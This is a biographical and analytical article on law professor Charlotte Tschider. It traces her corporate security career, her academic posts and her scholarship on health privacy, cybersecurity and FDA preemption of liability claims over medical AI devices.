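# Charlotte A. Tschider: from privacy and cybersecurity practice to health-law professor

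## Education and corporate career in her CV and biographical notes

Charlotte A. Tschider is a Professor of Law at Loyola University Chicago who writes about privacy, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and medical devices. Before teaching, she worked in corporate security and privacy at the retailer Target, the travel company Carlson Wagonlit and the medical device maker Medtronic. According to her Loyola faculty page, *Charlotte Tschider*, she joined the school in 2020 and has published one book of her own and one co-written book, with a third under contract. The sources for her career are a CV from late 2024, university web pages, interviews and her publications. Nearly all of them come from Tschider or her employers, so they are decent evidence of which posts she held but much weaker evidence of how well she did in them.

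### Three fields and an insulin pump

Information privacy law governs how organizations may collect, use and disclose personal information. Cybersecurity is the protection of systems and data against unauthorized access, alteration or loss. A hospital has a cybersecurity failure if a hacker copies its records, but even with flawless security it may break privacy law by selling them to an advertiser. Compliance is the work an organization does to meet legal and regulatory requirements, and compliance staff have to deal with both privacy and cybersecurity.

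Tschider distinguished intellectual property law, privacy law and cybersecurity in Loyola University Chicago School of Law's *IP Meets IT*, a December 2020 interview with a student blogger. She said that intellectual property law protects the assets of a person or organization and determines which assets do not deserve protection. Privacy law protects human beings, and its informational branch protects them as they are represented by their personal data. Cybersecurity applies protective measures to data, whether it matters to a company, such as a trade secret, or to an individual.

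Her example was a connected insulin pump whose wearer controls the insulin dose through a phone app. Patents probably protect the pump's design and function. The maker probably keeps the AI behind it, and the processes for building and testing that AI, as trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it confidential. The wearer's personal information is subject to HIPAA, the US federal law on the privacy and security of health information held by most care providers, insurers and their contractors. Tschider explained that HIPAA requires both privacy measures, such as a notice to the patient, and security controls on the information. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that contain AI. In her 2020 account, the FDA also recommends security controls, but to protect the wearer's physical safety.

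One weak spot in the app could cause different kinds of legal trouble, because an intruder might copy the software, read the wearer's records or change the dose. Tschider said only that healthcare privacy laws "likely" apply to the pump's data. Her caution is sensible, because whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information. It can cover a dosing record in a clinic's files but not the same record held by some other company.

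She called the fields "truly distinct" in that interview. In May 2024, in Loyola University Chicago's *AI expert*, she described classes that show students "these aren't discrete areas of the law". The two remarks are compatible if the first is about each field's purpose and the second is about products that involve all the fields at once.

### Degrees

According to her CV, her first two degrees were a BS in scientific and technical communication, with a concentration in genetics, and an MA in rhetoric and technical communication, both from the University of Minnesota. Her master's thesis was on copyright in scientific communication, and she told an interviewer from Loyola University Chicago School of Law that she had wanted to understand how scholars communicate their ideas and why. She also taught scientific and technical communication at Minnesota, according to *Charlotte Tschider, CIPP/US*,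 a short biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

None of these degrees is in computing, but Tschider taught herself to code at 15, as she recalled for Loyola University Chicago's *FACULTY PROFILE Charlotte Tschider*, and did information technology consulting while in graduate school. She also has a certificate from Auburn University in business analysis, which is roughly the work of establishing what an organization needs from a system before anyone builds it. Her research profile at Loyola University Chicago School of Law lists it as a "Master's Certificate".

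Tschider earned her JD at Hamline University School of Law in Minnesota between 2010 and 2015. She studied on weekends and kept her job in cybersecurity, so the degree took longer than the three years normal for full-time students. The school had no cybersecurity course at the time, so she worked on security problems in standard courses such as contracts, torts and criminal law.

### Corporate posts and certifications

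Tschider worked at Target from April 2008 to June 2014, the longest of the three corporate jobs in her CV. According to Mitchell Hamline's *Practitioner Profiles*, a series for law students, she led security incident response, risk management and risk governance there. Incident response means containing an attack or leak and finding out what happened. Risk management means deciding which weaknesses to fix and in what order, and risk governance sets the rules for who in the company may accept a risk rather than fix it. She also dealt with Target's contracting lawyers, which contributed to her decision to study law.

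In July 2014 she moved to Carlson Wagonlit Travel, a corporate travel company, as director of information security management, and stayed until October 2015. From January to May 2015, while finishing her law degree, she was also an extern at Brooks, Cameron and Huebsch, a patent law firm, where she drafted patent applications for cybersecurity inventions and pursued them before the US Patent and Trademark Office.

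After that, the notes and the CV are harder to reconcile. Tschider owned and ran CyberSimple Security, a Minnesota consultancy that advised small and large businesses on privacy and security. The CV also lists her at Medtronic from November 2015 to July 2020, which overlaps with her first full-time academic posts. Yet Mitchell Hamline lists Carlson Wagonlit as her most recent position before the consultancy and omits Medtronic, although the school was formed only in December 2015, when Hamline merged with William Mitchell College of Law. The IAPP biography also calls Carlson Wagonlit her "last corporate role". Both organizations may have used an old text, or Tschider may have counted Medtronic as consulting, since later biographies describe her industry work as a mix of management and "consultative" roles. The Medtronic dates rest on the CV, though several later notes confirm that she worked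 there.

A 2020 biography on bepress, which hosts academics' publication pages, lists two professional certifications for Tschider. The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), from the security association ISC2, requires a broad examination, covering topics from network security to risk management, and normally five years of paid security work. She also holds the IAPP's Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP) for both the United States and the European Union. The CIPP tests knowledge of a jurisdiction's privacy law and has no work requirement, so the CISSP is better evidence of practical experience. Tschider also sat on the IAPP's Training Advisory Board, which reviewed books and training materials for privacy professionals.

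### The 2013 Target breach

Attackers stole customer data from Target in late 2013, while she was there. The fullest early official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own forensic work. The attackers stole login credentials from a small Pennsylvania heating and refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They got in around November 12, and by the end of the month they had infected most of the company's payment terminals with software that copied card data while it was unencrypted in the terminals' memory.

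Target's detection software raised alerts as the attackers installed tools to move the data out. According to the Senate Commerce Committee staff, the security team did not respond. Target executives testified that they learned of the breach from the Justice Department on December 12, and the company confirmed it publicly a week later. Target said the breach affected about 40 million card accounts, and in January it added contact details for up to 70 million customers. The staff's figure of as many as 110 million customers appears to be the sum of the two, which would make it a maximum, since one shopper could be in both groups.

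State attorneys general, led by Connecticut and Illinois, later investigated Target and settled with the company for $18.5 million in 2017. The breach affected more than 41 million card accounts and contact information for more than 60 million customers, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Racine Announces $18.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Target Corporation*. Connecticut's attorney general, George Jepsen, blamed what the investigators believed were "inadequate data security protocols", according to his office's *AG Jepsen*.

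The case also shows that a company can comply with a security standard and still be breached. Target's chief financial officer testified that the company was certified under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before the attackers got in.

Tschider writes in her CV that she led teams at Target before, during and after the breach, and incident response was one of her areas. Neither the CV nor her biographical notes link her to seeing the alerts or deciding not to act on them, so they give no grounds for credit or blame. She had enrolled in law school three years before the breach, so it cannot have been her reason for going.

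### Ten years or nearly twenty

Accounts of her career differ on how long she worked in industry and how much of that work came before law school. According to her Loyola University Chicago faculty profile from the time of the COVID pandemic, she worked for 10 years before law school, including at Medtronic. In her CV, Medtronic comes after the law degree. The university's 2024 profile opens with "nearly two decades" of work before law school. Both profiles conflict with the CV, in which she started at Target only about two years before beginning her JD.

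Counting from April 2008, when she joined Target, the CV gives these lengths:

| Counting up to | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Start of law school, 2010 | 2 years |
| Law degree, 2015 | 7 years |
| First full-time academic post, 2018 | 10 years |
| End of the Medtronic post, July 2020 | 12 years |

The 10-year figure fits well if it measures the time before she became a full-time academic, and someone at Loyola may have attached it to the wrong event. Something similar seems to have happened in 2024. Further down the same page, Loyola University Chicago says she moved "to academia", rather than to law school, after nearly two decades. The "academia" wording is also older. It appeared in PMWC's *Speaker Profile* for a precision medicine conference in January 2019, and the law school still uses it.

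Even with the order corrected, the three corporate posts come to about 12 years, the last two of which overlap with teaching. A total of nearly twenty years would have to include earlier work, most likely the IT consulting she did in graduate school. The longer figure is at least consistent over time. Around 2016, Mitchell Hamline credited her with 15 years of leading technology teams and acting as a privacy liaison, which implies a start in about 2001. The phrase "nearly two decades", used in early 2019, implies about the same date.

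Tschider lists only selected jobs in her CV. It shows none between May 2005 and April 2008, perhaps because she left some out. Her IAPP biography mentions work in banking, but none of the three companies listed in the CV is a bank, so she probably had other employers or clients. The biography also says she led teams at Fortune 50 and Fortune 500 companies for 15 years, which the CV does not support. Her listed corporate posts covered about seven and a half years by the time she left Carlson Wagonlit in October 2015.

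## Academic posts, institute role and affiliations in university records

Tschider started teaching law part time in 2016, the year after she finished her law degree, and had a tenure-track job by 2020. Many law professors have followed a similar route, but hers was unusual because, according to her CV, she stayed at Medtronic until the month she joined Loyola.

### How US law schools hire

Tenure is a permanent academic appointment, which a university grants after reviewing a professor's research, teaching and service. A tenure-track post is a full-time job that leads to that review, usually after several years. Candidates for these posts normally need published articles, which are hard to write while practicing law full time. Many therefore first spend a year or more as a fellow or a visiting assistant professor. These temporary posts combine some teaching with time to write, and the two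 titles can describe much the same job. Adjuncts teach part time, usually alongside another job, and few go straight to the tenure track.

Loyola's recent hiring fits this pattern. In its advertisement for a job starting in August 2026, *School of Law, Assistant Professor of Law, Tenure Track*, Loyola describes the post as "entry-level" but asks for evidence of scholarship. Tyler Valeska, who joined as an assistant professor in 2024, had already been a fellow at Stanford and a teaching fellow at Cornell, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Meet our new professors and endowed chairs* (2024).

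Tschider's own posts were:

| Dates | School | Post | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | University of Minnesota | Graduate instructor | Graduate-student teaching, outside law |
| 2016–2020 | Mitchell Hamline | Adjunct and program designer | Part-time |
| 2018–2019 | DePaul | Jaharis Faculty Fellow | Temporary |
| 2019–2020 | Nebraska | Visiting assistant professor | Temporary |
| From July 2020 | Loyola University Chicago | Assistant, associate, then full professor | Began on the tenure track |
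| Listed in March 2026 | Emory | Adjunct professor | Part-time |

The Minnesota post gave her about three years of teaching experience, though it came before her corporate career and was not a step toward a law-school job. Her role at Mitchell Hamline went beyond that of most adjuncts, who teach a course or two and have little say in the rest of the curriculum.

### The Jaharis fellowship

In 2018 Tschider moved to DePaul University in Chicago as its Jaharis Faculty Fellow in Health Law and Intellectual Property. The fellowship was only a few years old. In *Jaharis Faculty Fellow in Health Law and Intellectual Property* (2015), DePaul University College of Law announced a new endowment to pay for research and courses where the two fields meet. Tschider's insulin pump falls in that area because it involves both trade secrets and FDA oversight.

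The fellowship is also meant to help people become law professors. Fellows have mentors from DePaul's health law institute and its center for intellectual property and information technology. *LAST CALL*, an undated notice from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law research center, lists the requirements as a law degree, excellent writing skills, and either relevant job experience or relevant scholarship. Another advanced degree was preferred. On paper, Tschider was a good match, with a master's degree and a current job at a medical device maker.

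The notice mentioned only intellectual property and health law. The current description, in DePaul Law's *Jaharis Faculty Fellows in Health Law & Intellectual Property*, adds information technology and specifies that health law be "broadly construed". This is closer to Tschider's work, which is mostly on privacy and cybersecurity rather than patents or copyright.

DePaul does not promise its fellows a permanent job. For 2021–22, the university advertised the fellowship in its *Term Faculty (Non-Tenure Track)*, at the rank of instructor or professional lecturer. Tschider's terms three years earlier may have differed in detail, but she left after one year.

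Seven of the eight past fellows that DePaul Law lists are now law professors, including Tschider and Richard Weinmeyer, who both went to Loyola. This is a good record, but it can't show how much the fellowship helped, because DePaul chose people who already wanted academic careers and seemed likely to get them.

### Nebraska and the overlap with Medtronic

Tschider spent the 2019–2020 academic year as a visiting assistant professor at the University of Nebraska College of Law, her second temporary post in a row.

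Tschider's CV lists her at Medtronic throughout both the DePaul fellowship and the Nebraska year, and at Mitchell Hamline until 2020. At least on paper, she held a full-time academic post, a corporate post and an adjunct post during each of those two academic years.

The biography that bepress published in 2020 gives a different order, with her work for Target, Carlson Wagonlit and "most recently" Medtronic coming before her time in academia. This would agree with the CV if academia began at Loyola, but the biography also counts DePaul and Nebraska among her academic posts. She may have cut her hours at Medtronic or worked there as a consultant. It is also possible that the CV's end date is wrong or that the biography is simplified.

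If the CV is right, Tschider was writing and teaching about medical devices while Medtronic, a device maker, was paying her. That gave her current knowledge of the industry, but also a financial interest that readers of her work from those two years would want to know about. The overlap is not evidence that Medtronic influenced what she wrote.

### Rank at Loyola

Tschider joined Loyola University Chicago in July 2020. The university's *Faculty Convocation 2020* (2020) lists her as the only assistant professor among the law school's eight new full-time faculty that year. The others included lecturers, fellows and two professors of higher rank.

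By May 2024 she was an associate professor, according to a profile from Loyola University Chicago School of Law. The title alone does not establish that she had tenure by then, although many universities grant the two together. In February 2026, for example, FSU Law (2026) announced that three professors at Florida State University had received tenure and promotion to associate professor at the same time. Loyola's 2020 convocation list also includes several promotions to "Associate Professor with Tenure" in arts and sciences and in business.

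Tschider's CV from late 2024 gives her title as "Associate Professor (pre-tenure)", so she had moved up a rank but did not yet have tenure. Loyola University Chicago's *Faculty Convocation 2024* (2024) is consistent with this. Its list of tenure and promotion decisions for 2024–25 has no entries for the law school, although the 2020 list included a law professor.

In June 2026 her faculty page at Loyola University Chicago School of Law listed her as Professor of Law, the most senior of the three ranks. The change must have come after the CV, but the page doesn't give a date or mention tenure. Full professors at US law schools usually have tenure, which is a reason to think she does too, but a job title is weaker evidence than a record of the tenure decision.

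Several other institutions still use the older title:

- Emory University School of Law called her an associate professor at Loyola in March 2026. This may have been correct at the time.
- Lawfare's *Charlotte A. Tschider*, a contributor page on a site about law and national security, did so in August 2026. It also described her book *Cyborg Health* as forthcoming in 2025, so nobody had updated the text for some time.
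- DePaul Law did so in August 2026 as well. Its page names a fellow for 2025–2027, so someone had edited it fairly recently, but they may not have checked what every past fellow was doing.

Loyola is her employer and is the best source for her rank, so the older titles elsewhere are probably just out of date.

### Courses and the Beazley Institute

In a May 2024 interview with Loyola University Chicago School of Law, Tschider described a course on health information privacy and cybersecurity that she was to teach that fall. She said it covered what healthcare AI means for both subjects. A hospital lawyer might need all of this when the hospital buys a single piece of software that reads scans, because the lawyer has to ask where the training data came from, who can see the patients' records and how the vendor protects them.

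The Beazley Institute for Health Law and Policy runs the health-law programs at Loyola University Chicago's law school, which include degrees for lawyers and for healthcare workers who do not plan to practice law. Some of the teaching is online, and the website for the online programs included Tschider in its *Faculty and Administration Profiles* in 2024.

Tschider's CV lists the Beazley Institute under service, beside her work advising a student health-law journal. Service covers work for the school such as sitting on committees and helping student organizations. The entry shows that she contributed to the institute but does not show that she ran it. In 2024 the institute's co-chairs included Nadia Sawicki, another Loyola law professor (Loyola University Chicago, 2024). Tschider's 2026 faculty page does not mention the institute, so her role may have ended or may have seemed too minor to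 include.

Her Loyola title does not name a field either. Her research profile at Loyola University Chicago School of Law lists three fields: science and technology law, privacy law, and health law and policy. "Health-law professor" fairly describes much of her work, but health law was part of her title only during her fellowship at DePaul.

### Teaching at Emory

Tschider is also an adjunct professor at Emory University in Atlanta. In March 2026 Emory University School of Law listed one course for her, Artificial Intelligence and Health Care for Professionals. The title suggests that the course is for working professionals rather than ordinary law students. Emory gives no dates for the course, so it is unclear when she first taught it or whether she has taught it since March.

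This is the same kind of job she had at Mitchell Hamline, but in 2016 she was a practitioner who taught on the side. By 2026 she was a full-time professor at Loyola, without a named chair, and Emory was bringing her in as a specialist from another school.

### Scholarly, government and private advisory work

Tschider helps to organize the Cybersecurity Law and Policy Scholars Conference, which takes place every year, and is a guest co-convenor for Emory's Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence. At events like these, professors usually present unfinished papers and get comments before they publish. Organizers often help decide who takes part, so the roles suggest that others in the field trust her judgment. These are the best supported of her outside roles, because Loyola University Chicago listed both in 2024 and its School of Law still listed them in June 2026.

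Her government work is harder to confirm. The late-2024 CV lists a German health-data initiative and a White House group on cybersecurity liability, which concerns who pays when insecure software or a poorly protected system causes harm. In 2023, the Biden administration proposed that software makers should bear more of that cost. A new president took office in January 2025, a few months after the date of the CV, so the White House group may no longer exist.

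The German initiative may well have continued, but the 2026 faculty page names neither group. It mentions only that she "regularly consults" on state and federal statutes, regulation and policy, which could mean drafting part of a proposal or attending one meeting.

She has also advised private organizations. In an interview from her years as an assistant professor, she told Loyola University Chicago that developers of healthcare AI often asked her about business plans that existing law did not clearly cover. Small businesses came to her for help with privacy and cybersecurity. She also recalled presenting with one of the people who had drafted recent FDA guidance on AI, but she did not claim to have held a post at the agency.

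Tschider was on the roster of Fulbright Specialists from 2017 to 2022. Fulbright is the US government's international exchange program, and its specialist roster lists approved academics and other professionals whom institutions abroad can invite for projects that generally last two to six weeks. A specialist might teach a short course or help a university plan a new program.

A Fulbright research fellowship is a much larger commitment, awarded for a particular project and usually involving several months or longer abroad. A place on the specialist roster means reviewers considered the person qualified, but it doesn't guarantee an invitation. The dates on Tschider's CV cover her period of eligibility, not a stay abroad. She joined the roster a year before her first full-time academic post, which was possible because the program accepts experienced practitioners as well as professors.

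## How she explains the move into law

Tschider traces her decision to study law to a supplier contract she worked on at Target. The company's contracting lawyers told her that they didn't understand its cybersecurity terms. She recalled in *Tech savvy*, a Loyola University Chicago interview, that they were "excellent attorneys", but she came away thinking that the profession needed people who understood both technology and law. The interview is undated but probably comes from 2020 to 2022, because Loyola calls her an assistant professor in it and she mentions employers hiring during the COVID epidemic.

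Cybersecurity terms might require a supplier to encrypt customer data, report a breach within a few days or let Target inspect its systems. A lawyer can copy them from an older contract without knowing much about security. But if the supplier asks to change the wording, someone has to work out whether the new version leaves the data less safe. A security manager can do that, but may miss how the change affects Target's chances of recovering its losses in court.

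If her CV is right, the conversation took place between April 2008, when she joined Target, and 2010, when she started law school. Tschider described it at least ten years later. In another interview, which Loyola University Chicago School of Law published on December 31, 2020, she said that managing a few security incidents and working with the contracting team had shown her that most attorneys, even intellectual property lawyers with scientific training, lacked the expertise for cybersecurity issues. She didn't mention a particular contract. The two accounts are consistent, but the 2020 one makes the decision sound more gradual. The contract may be her best example of a problem she had run into several times.

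An earlier remark fits less neatly with the explanation that she enrolled because she saw lawyers struggling with technology. Mitchell Hamline School of Law (2016) invited students to a career conversation with her that September, when she was running her consultancy. Asked for something about her career that she hadn't anticipated during law school, she told the school it was "the amount of overlap between technology, business, and the law". She probably expected some overlap and found more.

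These interviews are good evidence of how Tschider understands her career and which parts she likes to emphasize, but weaker evidence of why she moved into law. For example, a law degree could also have helped her win a promotion or move into better-paid work, and the Loyola interviewers didn't ask about that.

Her interviewers also had reasons to be friendly. Loyola, her employer, published both accounts of her time with Target's lawyers and a third interview in May 2024. Her CV lists an August 2022 appearance on Tech Refactored, a podcast from a technology policy center in Nebraska, where she had taught two years earlier. The podcast's host, Gus Hurwitz, wrote a cybersecurity law book with her.

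### Studying security without a security course

Tschider told Loyola University Chicago School of Law that she looked for security problems in civil procedure, business law, contracts, torts and criminal law while at her weekend law school.

If someone steals a company's customer records, a student in contracts can ask whether a supplier broke a promise to protect them. In torts, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, the student can ask whether the company took reasonable care and whether customers who lost no money suffered a harm the law recognizes. Criminal law deals with the thief. Civil procedure determines which court can hear the case and whether thousands of customers can sue together, and business law covers what the directors should have done. A student who works this way learns ordinary legal doctrine along with the security problem, but could easily miss specialized statutes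 such as HIPAA, which standard courses rarely cover.

Later in her degree, she got to know her professors through independent studies and by asking them to review papers she wanted to publish. She told the student blogger that she wished she had done this sooner because it "opened doors" and improved her grades. She also advised students to make a schedule and stick to it without exceptions, because many of them have a job on top of classes and interviews.

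Those papers may explain the later part of her career better than the Target contract does. The contract is a good reason for a security manager to want a law degree, but not for a lawyer to leave practice and teach. Her Loyola interviewers never asked directly about that second move. She came closest to explaining it in 2020, when she said that most professors teach because they love learning and enjoy teaching students.

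In February 2018, Tschider was still writing "in her spare time", according to *Getting Rid of the Tightrope Between Work and Life*, an episode of The Resilient Lawyer podcast that introduced her as a consultant and affiliated professor. She started her fellowship at DePaul later that year.

### Technology before law

Tschider wants students to learn how a technology works before they decide how to regulate it. In May 2024 she told Loyola University Chicago that she teaches "just the basics", enough for a lawyer to talk to the people building an AI system and work out whether it breaks any current law. In the undated interview, she said that her scholarship also explains the technology so that readers can make up their own minds, because without that knowledge they can't tell whether a law will push things in the right direction.

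On Tech Refactored, Tschider explained that developers of medical AI feed a large amount of selected data into a system, which finds relationships in the data and creates an algorithm that makes recommendations or controls a device. For diabetes, the data might cover a person's meals, activities, other medications and how their body is functioning. The system might then recommend a better insulin dose than it could from one piece of information. Some systems, called neural networks, have many layers of decision making that the user can't see.

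A lawyer who knows this much can ask a developer whether the training data came from people like the patients who will use the device, but would still need an expert to check the answer. Tschider seems to accept this division of labor, since in all three Loyola interviews she talked about lawyers or their clients needing to ask the right questions.

Knowing how a system works doesn't settle what the law should require of it. In the undated interview, she said one of the biggest challenges in AI is the question "What does good look like?" Lawyers find it very hard to choose a direction when the industry can't agree on standards.

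This is a problem in court as well as in legislation. In a negligence case, a judge or jury often compares what a company did with what careful companies in the same business normally do. If some developers retest their software after every update and others once a year, the comparison doesn't help much.

Even an agreed standard offers limited protection, since attackers got into Target's systems despite its certification. Lawmakers also can't always wait for companies to agree, because patients are already using the devices. Tschider said in the same interview that she had been pressing the FDA to do better, and she wasn't arguing for delay.

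### Who sees the data

Tschider told Loyola University Chicago that other privacy scholars often say young people don't care about privacy. She thinks they do care who sees something, even if they don't mind sharing it. Someone may happily show friends party pictures but not want a grandmother to see them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a fuller version of this idea, called contextual integrity, in 2004. She argues that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person disclosed it.

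Tschider drew her medical example from her work with healthcare providers. She said their biggest problem was relatives and former partners looking at patients' files without authorization, perhaps during a divorce. Patients rarely think about this when they see a doctor because they are worried about getting the right treatment. Tschider gave no figures, so "biggest" is her impression from the providers she knew.

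To solve this problem, a hospital has to limit which records each employee can open and check who has opened them. Keeping hackers out isn't enough, because encrypting the files won't help if the former partner works there and has a login.

On Tech Refactored, Tschider explained that she preferred the term "data policy" to "data privacy" partly because some harms from data don't depend on who sees it. Poor security could leave someone with a pacemaker that doesn't work, even if nobody misuses any personal information. A device could also be secure and have a clear privacy policy, yet work worse for some racial groups because its developers used unrepresentative data.

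### The artificial pancreas

The artificial pancreas was Tschider's main example of AI that could physically hurt people. A sensor measures the wearer's glucose, software calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it without a clinician approving each dose. She said in the undated interview that one such device, designed to work autonomously, was in its third set of clinical trials.

She distinguished devices that manage a condition, like the artificial pancreas, from those that diagnose one. If diagnostic software misreads a scan, a radiologist may notice before anyone acts on it. An artificial pancreas can deliver a wrong dose right away, and too much insulin can cause seizures or death. A fault in the software could also affect everyone who has the device. Tschider thought people paid too little attention to this kind of AI, although it could cause the most injury.

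She was describing a risk and didn't claim that such a device had killed anyone. In her scenario, a manufacturer tests its AI badly and the FDA has no AI experts to review how the company built it. She didn't say how many experts the FDA had. What patients would do without the device also matters, because people who work out their own insulin doses make mistakes too.

Having a person check the device may not help as much as it seems. She said on Tech Refactored that the FDA tends to be less concerned when a doctor or patient can second-guess the device's recommendation. But patients may find the device hard to use, and doctors may not understand how it works because they receive only limited information about it. Either could then easily approve a bad recommendation.

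Tschider told Loyola University Chicago that technology people can use at home could make a big difference to those who can't easily get care. She said that, apart from her scholarship, advising start-ups in this area was the work she found most motivating. Her former employer Medtronic sells insulin pumps, but she didn't name the maker of the artificial pancreas.

### Her statement about the FDA

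When Loyola asked which research made her proudest, Tschider chose her work on AI and connected medical devices. She had been publishing and pushing the FDA to do better, and then noticed that the agency was taking AI "a little more seriously." She felt that she had made a difference to people who depend on the devices.

She was right that the FDA was paying more attention. It published a discussion paper on AI in medical devices in April 2019 and an action plan in January 2021. Her influence on this is much harder to establish, because manufacturers, doctors and other academics also wanted the agency to act, and companies were sending it more and more AI devices to review. The FDA might well have done the same without her articles.

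The only direct contact she mentioned was presenting with a drafter of the FDA's AI guidance. The drafter may have learned something from her, but people often present together because they already work on the same subject, and if the guidance was already out, the presentation came too late to change it.

The FDA's public records would be a better place to look for influence. The agency usually publishes draft guidance and opens a docket, where anyone can comment, before it issues the final version. If Tschider had proposed a specific test in a comment and the FDA had then added it to the final text, she could reasonably claim to have influenced the guidance. A citation of one of her articles would at least show that the drafters knew her work.

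In the interview, she mentioned neither a comment nor a citation. A missing citation would not prove much, because FDA guidance mostly cites statutes, regulations and technical standards, and staff can learn from a law review article without citing it. Even if she changed the guidance, patients would benefit only if manufacturers then built safer devices, and FDA guidance generally isn't binding on them.

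## What her publications argue about privacy, security and medical AI

Tschider often argues in her articles that the law relies on people who don't know enough to catch a problem, such as patients reading consent forms or doctors reading warnings.

US privacy law relies heavily on consent, and organizations often treat a signed form as proof that they respected the patient's choice. In "The Consent Myth" (Washington University Law Review, 2019), Tschider argues that this approach works badly for connected health devices and AI. Someone who agrees to share glucose readings with an app can't know what an AI system will later infer from them. Her subtitle calls for "improving choice for patients of the future", which a longer consent form would not do. She cited the article in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence* (2021) when discussing how AI that developers haven't tuned for a community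 may be less safe or effective for its members, a problem that consent can't solve.

"Locking Down 'Reasonable' Cybersecurity Duty" (Yale Law & Policy Review, 2023) is about what organizations owe the people whose data they hold. After a cyberattack, victims often have to show that the organization failed to take reasonable security measures, but the law rarely specifies what those are. Tschider describes attacks that can succeed even against objectively reasonable security. In "Humans Outside the Loop" (2024), she concludes that courts should ask whether an organization neglected a measure that could reasonably be expected of it, rather than find it careless just because its technology failed. On this approach, the alerts Target left unanswered would be evidence of carelessness, but the theft of card data would not prove it by itself.

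She has also written a book for practitioners, *International Cybersecurity and Privacy Law in Practice*, and co-written a textbook, *Cybersecurity: An Interdisciplinary Problem*. A third book, *Cyborg Health*, with the rhetoric scholar Krista Kennedy, was expected in 2025, according to her CV, but Loyola still listed it as under contract in June 2026.

### Product liability and the two routes through the FDA

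Most of her recent work is about who pays when medical AI hurts someone. Product liability lets an injured person recover from the maker or seller of a product with a defect in its design, its warnings, or the manufacture of a particular item. These are mostly state-law claims, and federal law sometimes displaces them, which is called preemption.

For medical devices, preemption depends largely on how the device reached the market:

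| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical device | New and high-risk | Similar to one already on sale |
| What the maker must show | Safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical trials | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device |
| Leading Supreme Court case | *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) |
| State injury claims | Federal law preempts most of them | Most can go ahead |

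The difference comes from a 1976 federal law that bars states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Riegel*, the Court reasoned that a verdict against a device's maker can work like a state requirement, because the jury in effect demands a safer design than the one the FDA approved. A 510(k) clearance mainly establishes that a device resembles an older one, and it sets no comparable requirements for the device itself.

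Even after premarket approval, a patient can bring a "parallel claim", which alleges that the maker broke a federal requirement. But the room for such claims is narrow. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients can't sue over fraud on the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job.

Tschider accepts that a company that has paid for a demanding FDA review shouldn't have to pay again in court for a design the agency examined and accepted. She notes that about 95% of devices on the market fall outside this kind of preemption. She is concerned about the small group with the highest risks, where the FDA may approve a device without properly examining its AI.

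Medtronic, her former employer, was the defendant in both *Lohr* and *Riegel*. Her author's note in the 2021 article mentions Loyola but not Medtronic. Her proposals did not serve the company's interests, however, because they would make device makers easier to sue.

### Why she doubts the FDA's review

Tschider uses the term "dynamic inscrutability" for AI that keeps learning in use and whose decisions even its creators can't explain. Patients may therefore depend on a different version from the one tested in a clinical trial. She contrasts this with "locked" AI, which stays the same after release. She thinks locked AI probably poses less risk if the FDA has really reviewed it.

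She also argues that the FDA may review the parts of a system separately. A surgical robot might need premarket approval while the AI that directs its movements gets only a 510(k) review, and a court could then treat the whole system as fully reviewed. The reviewers may also know more about cardiology than about software. The advisory panel for circulatory devices that she looked up had four cardiologists and one expert in regulatory affairs.

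That roster is weak evidence, because the panels are outside advisers and FDA staff do most of the reviewing. Tschider concedes that nobody outside the agency knows how much expert direction staff and panels give on software. Her best support comes from the related field of cybersecurity. In 2018 the health department's inspector general found that the FDA almost always cleared or approved the cybersecurity of networked devices, and urged the agency to build cybersecurity into its premarket reviews.

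### A wrong insulin dose

Suppose a patient with type 1 diabetes wears a pump whose AI misjudges a dose overnight, and the patient has a seizure and is permanently injured. The pump's maker bought the AI from a start-up. Tschider considers this arrangement realistic, writing in a footnote that start-up device makers she had recently worked with often used other companies' AI software. She draws on her own industry experience more clearly in that footnote than anywhere else in the article.

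If the pump went through premarket approval, she expects the maker to ask the court to dismiss the case as preempted, and she expects the maker usually to win. She would have the court ask three things before agreeing:

- **Did the full review include the AI?** If the FDA cleared the software separately through 510(k), and didn't examine it again as part of the pump's approval, the claim should go ahead.
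- **Did the FDA check the part of the design that caused the injury?** The court would look for a relevant federal requirement, reading the word broadly enough to include FDA guidance. It would then look for evidence of an actual review, such as checklists or letters. A company couldn't rely on the review while keeping the proof confidential.
- **Has the AI changed since approval?** If it was designed to keep learning, the court would presume that it had changed, and the maker would have to prove otherwise.

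The question about separate software has the best legal support. In *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), a federal appeals court looked at the status of the hip-implant component that allegedly caused the injury, rather than the whole system. It held that federal law preempted the patient's negligence and strict liability claims over that component because it had premarket approval. The same reasoning could help a patient whose injury came from a component with only 510(k) clearance. Tschider worries, however, that courts will extend the larger device's protection to such a component.

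Her use of guidance is harder to defend. The FDA describes its guidance as non-binding, so a court would be holding a company to something the agency doesn't strictly require. *Buckman* also makes judges wary of second-guessing dealings between companies and the FDA. Tschider acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never treated a lack of agency expertise, or a split review, as a reason to avoid preemption. A trial judge who wanted to follow her would have to do so consistently with *Riegel*, and some courts read even ordinary parallel claims narrowly.

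Tschider's recurring example was the iLet, a "bionic pancreas" from Beta Bionics that was still in trials, and she analyzed what would happen if it had premarket approval. In May 2023 the FDA cleared it through 510(k) instead, so *Lohr* would help an injured wearer. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, which also adjusts insulin automatically, received premarket approval that year. Two patients with the same injury could therefore face very different obstacles. This supports her view that the system protects patients unevenly, but it also means preemption affects fewer AI devices than her example suggested.

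In December 2022, Congress weakened her argument about changing software by allowing the FDA to approve a maker's plan for future changes. If the pump's AI changed only as the plan allowed, the maker could argue that the FDA had reviewed the changes too.

### The warning to the doctor

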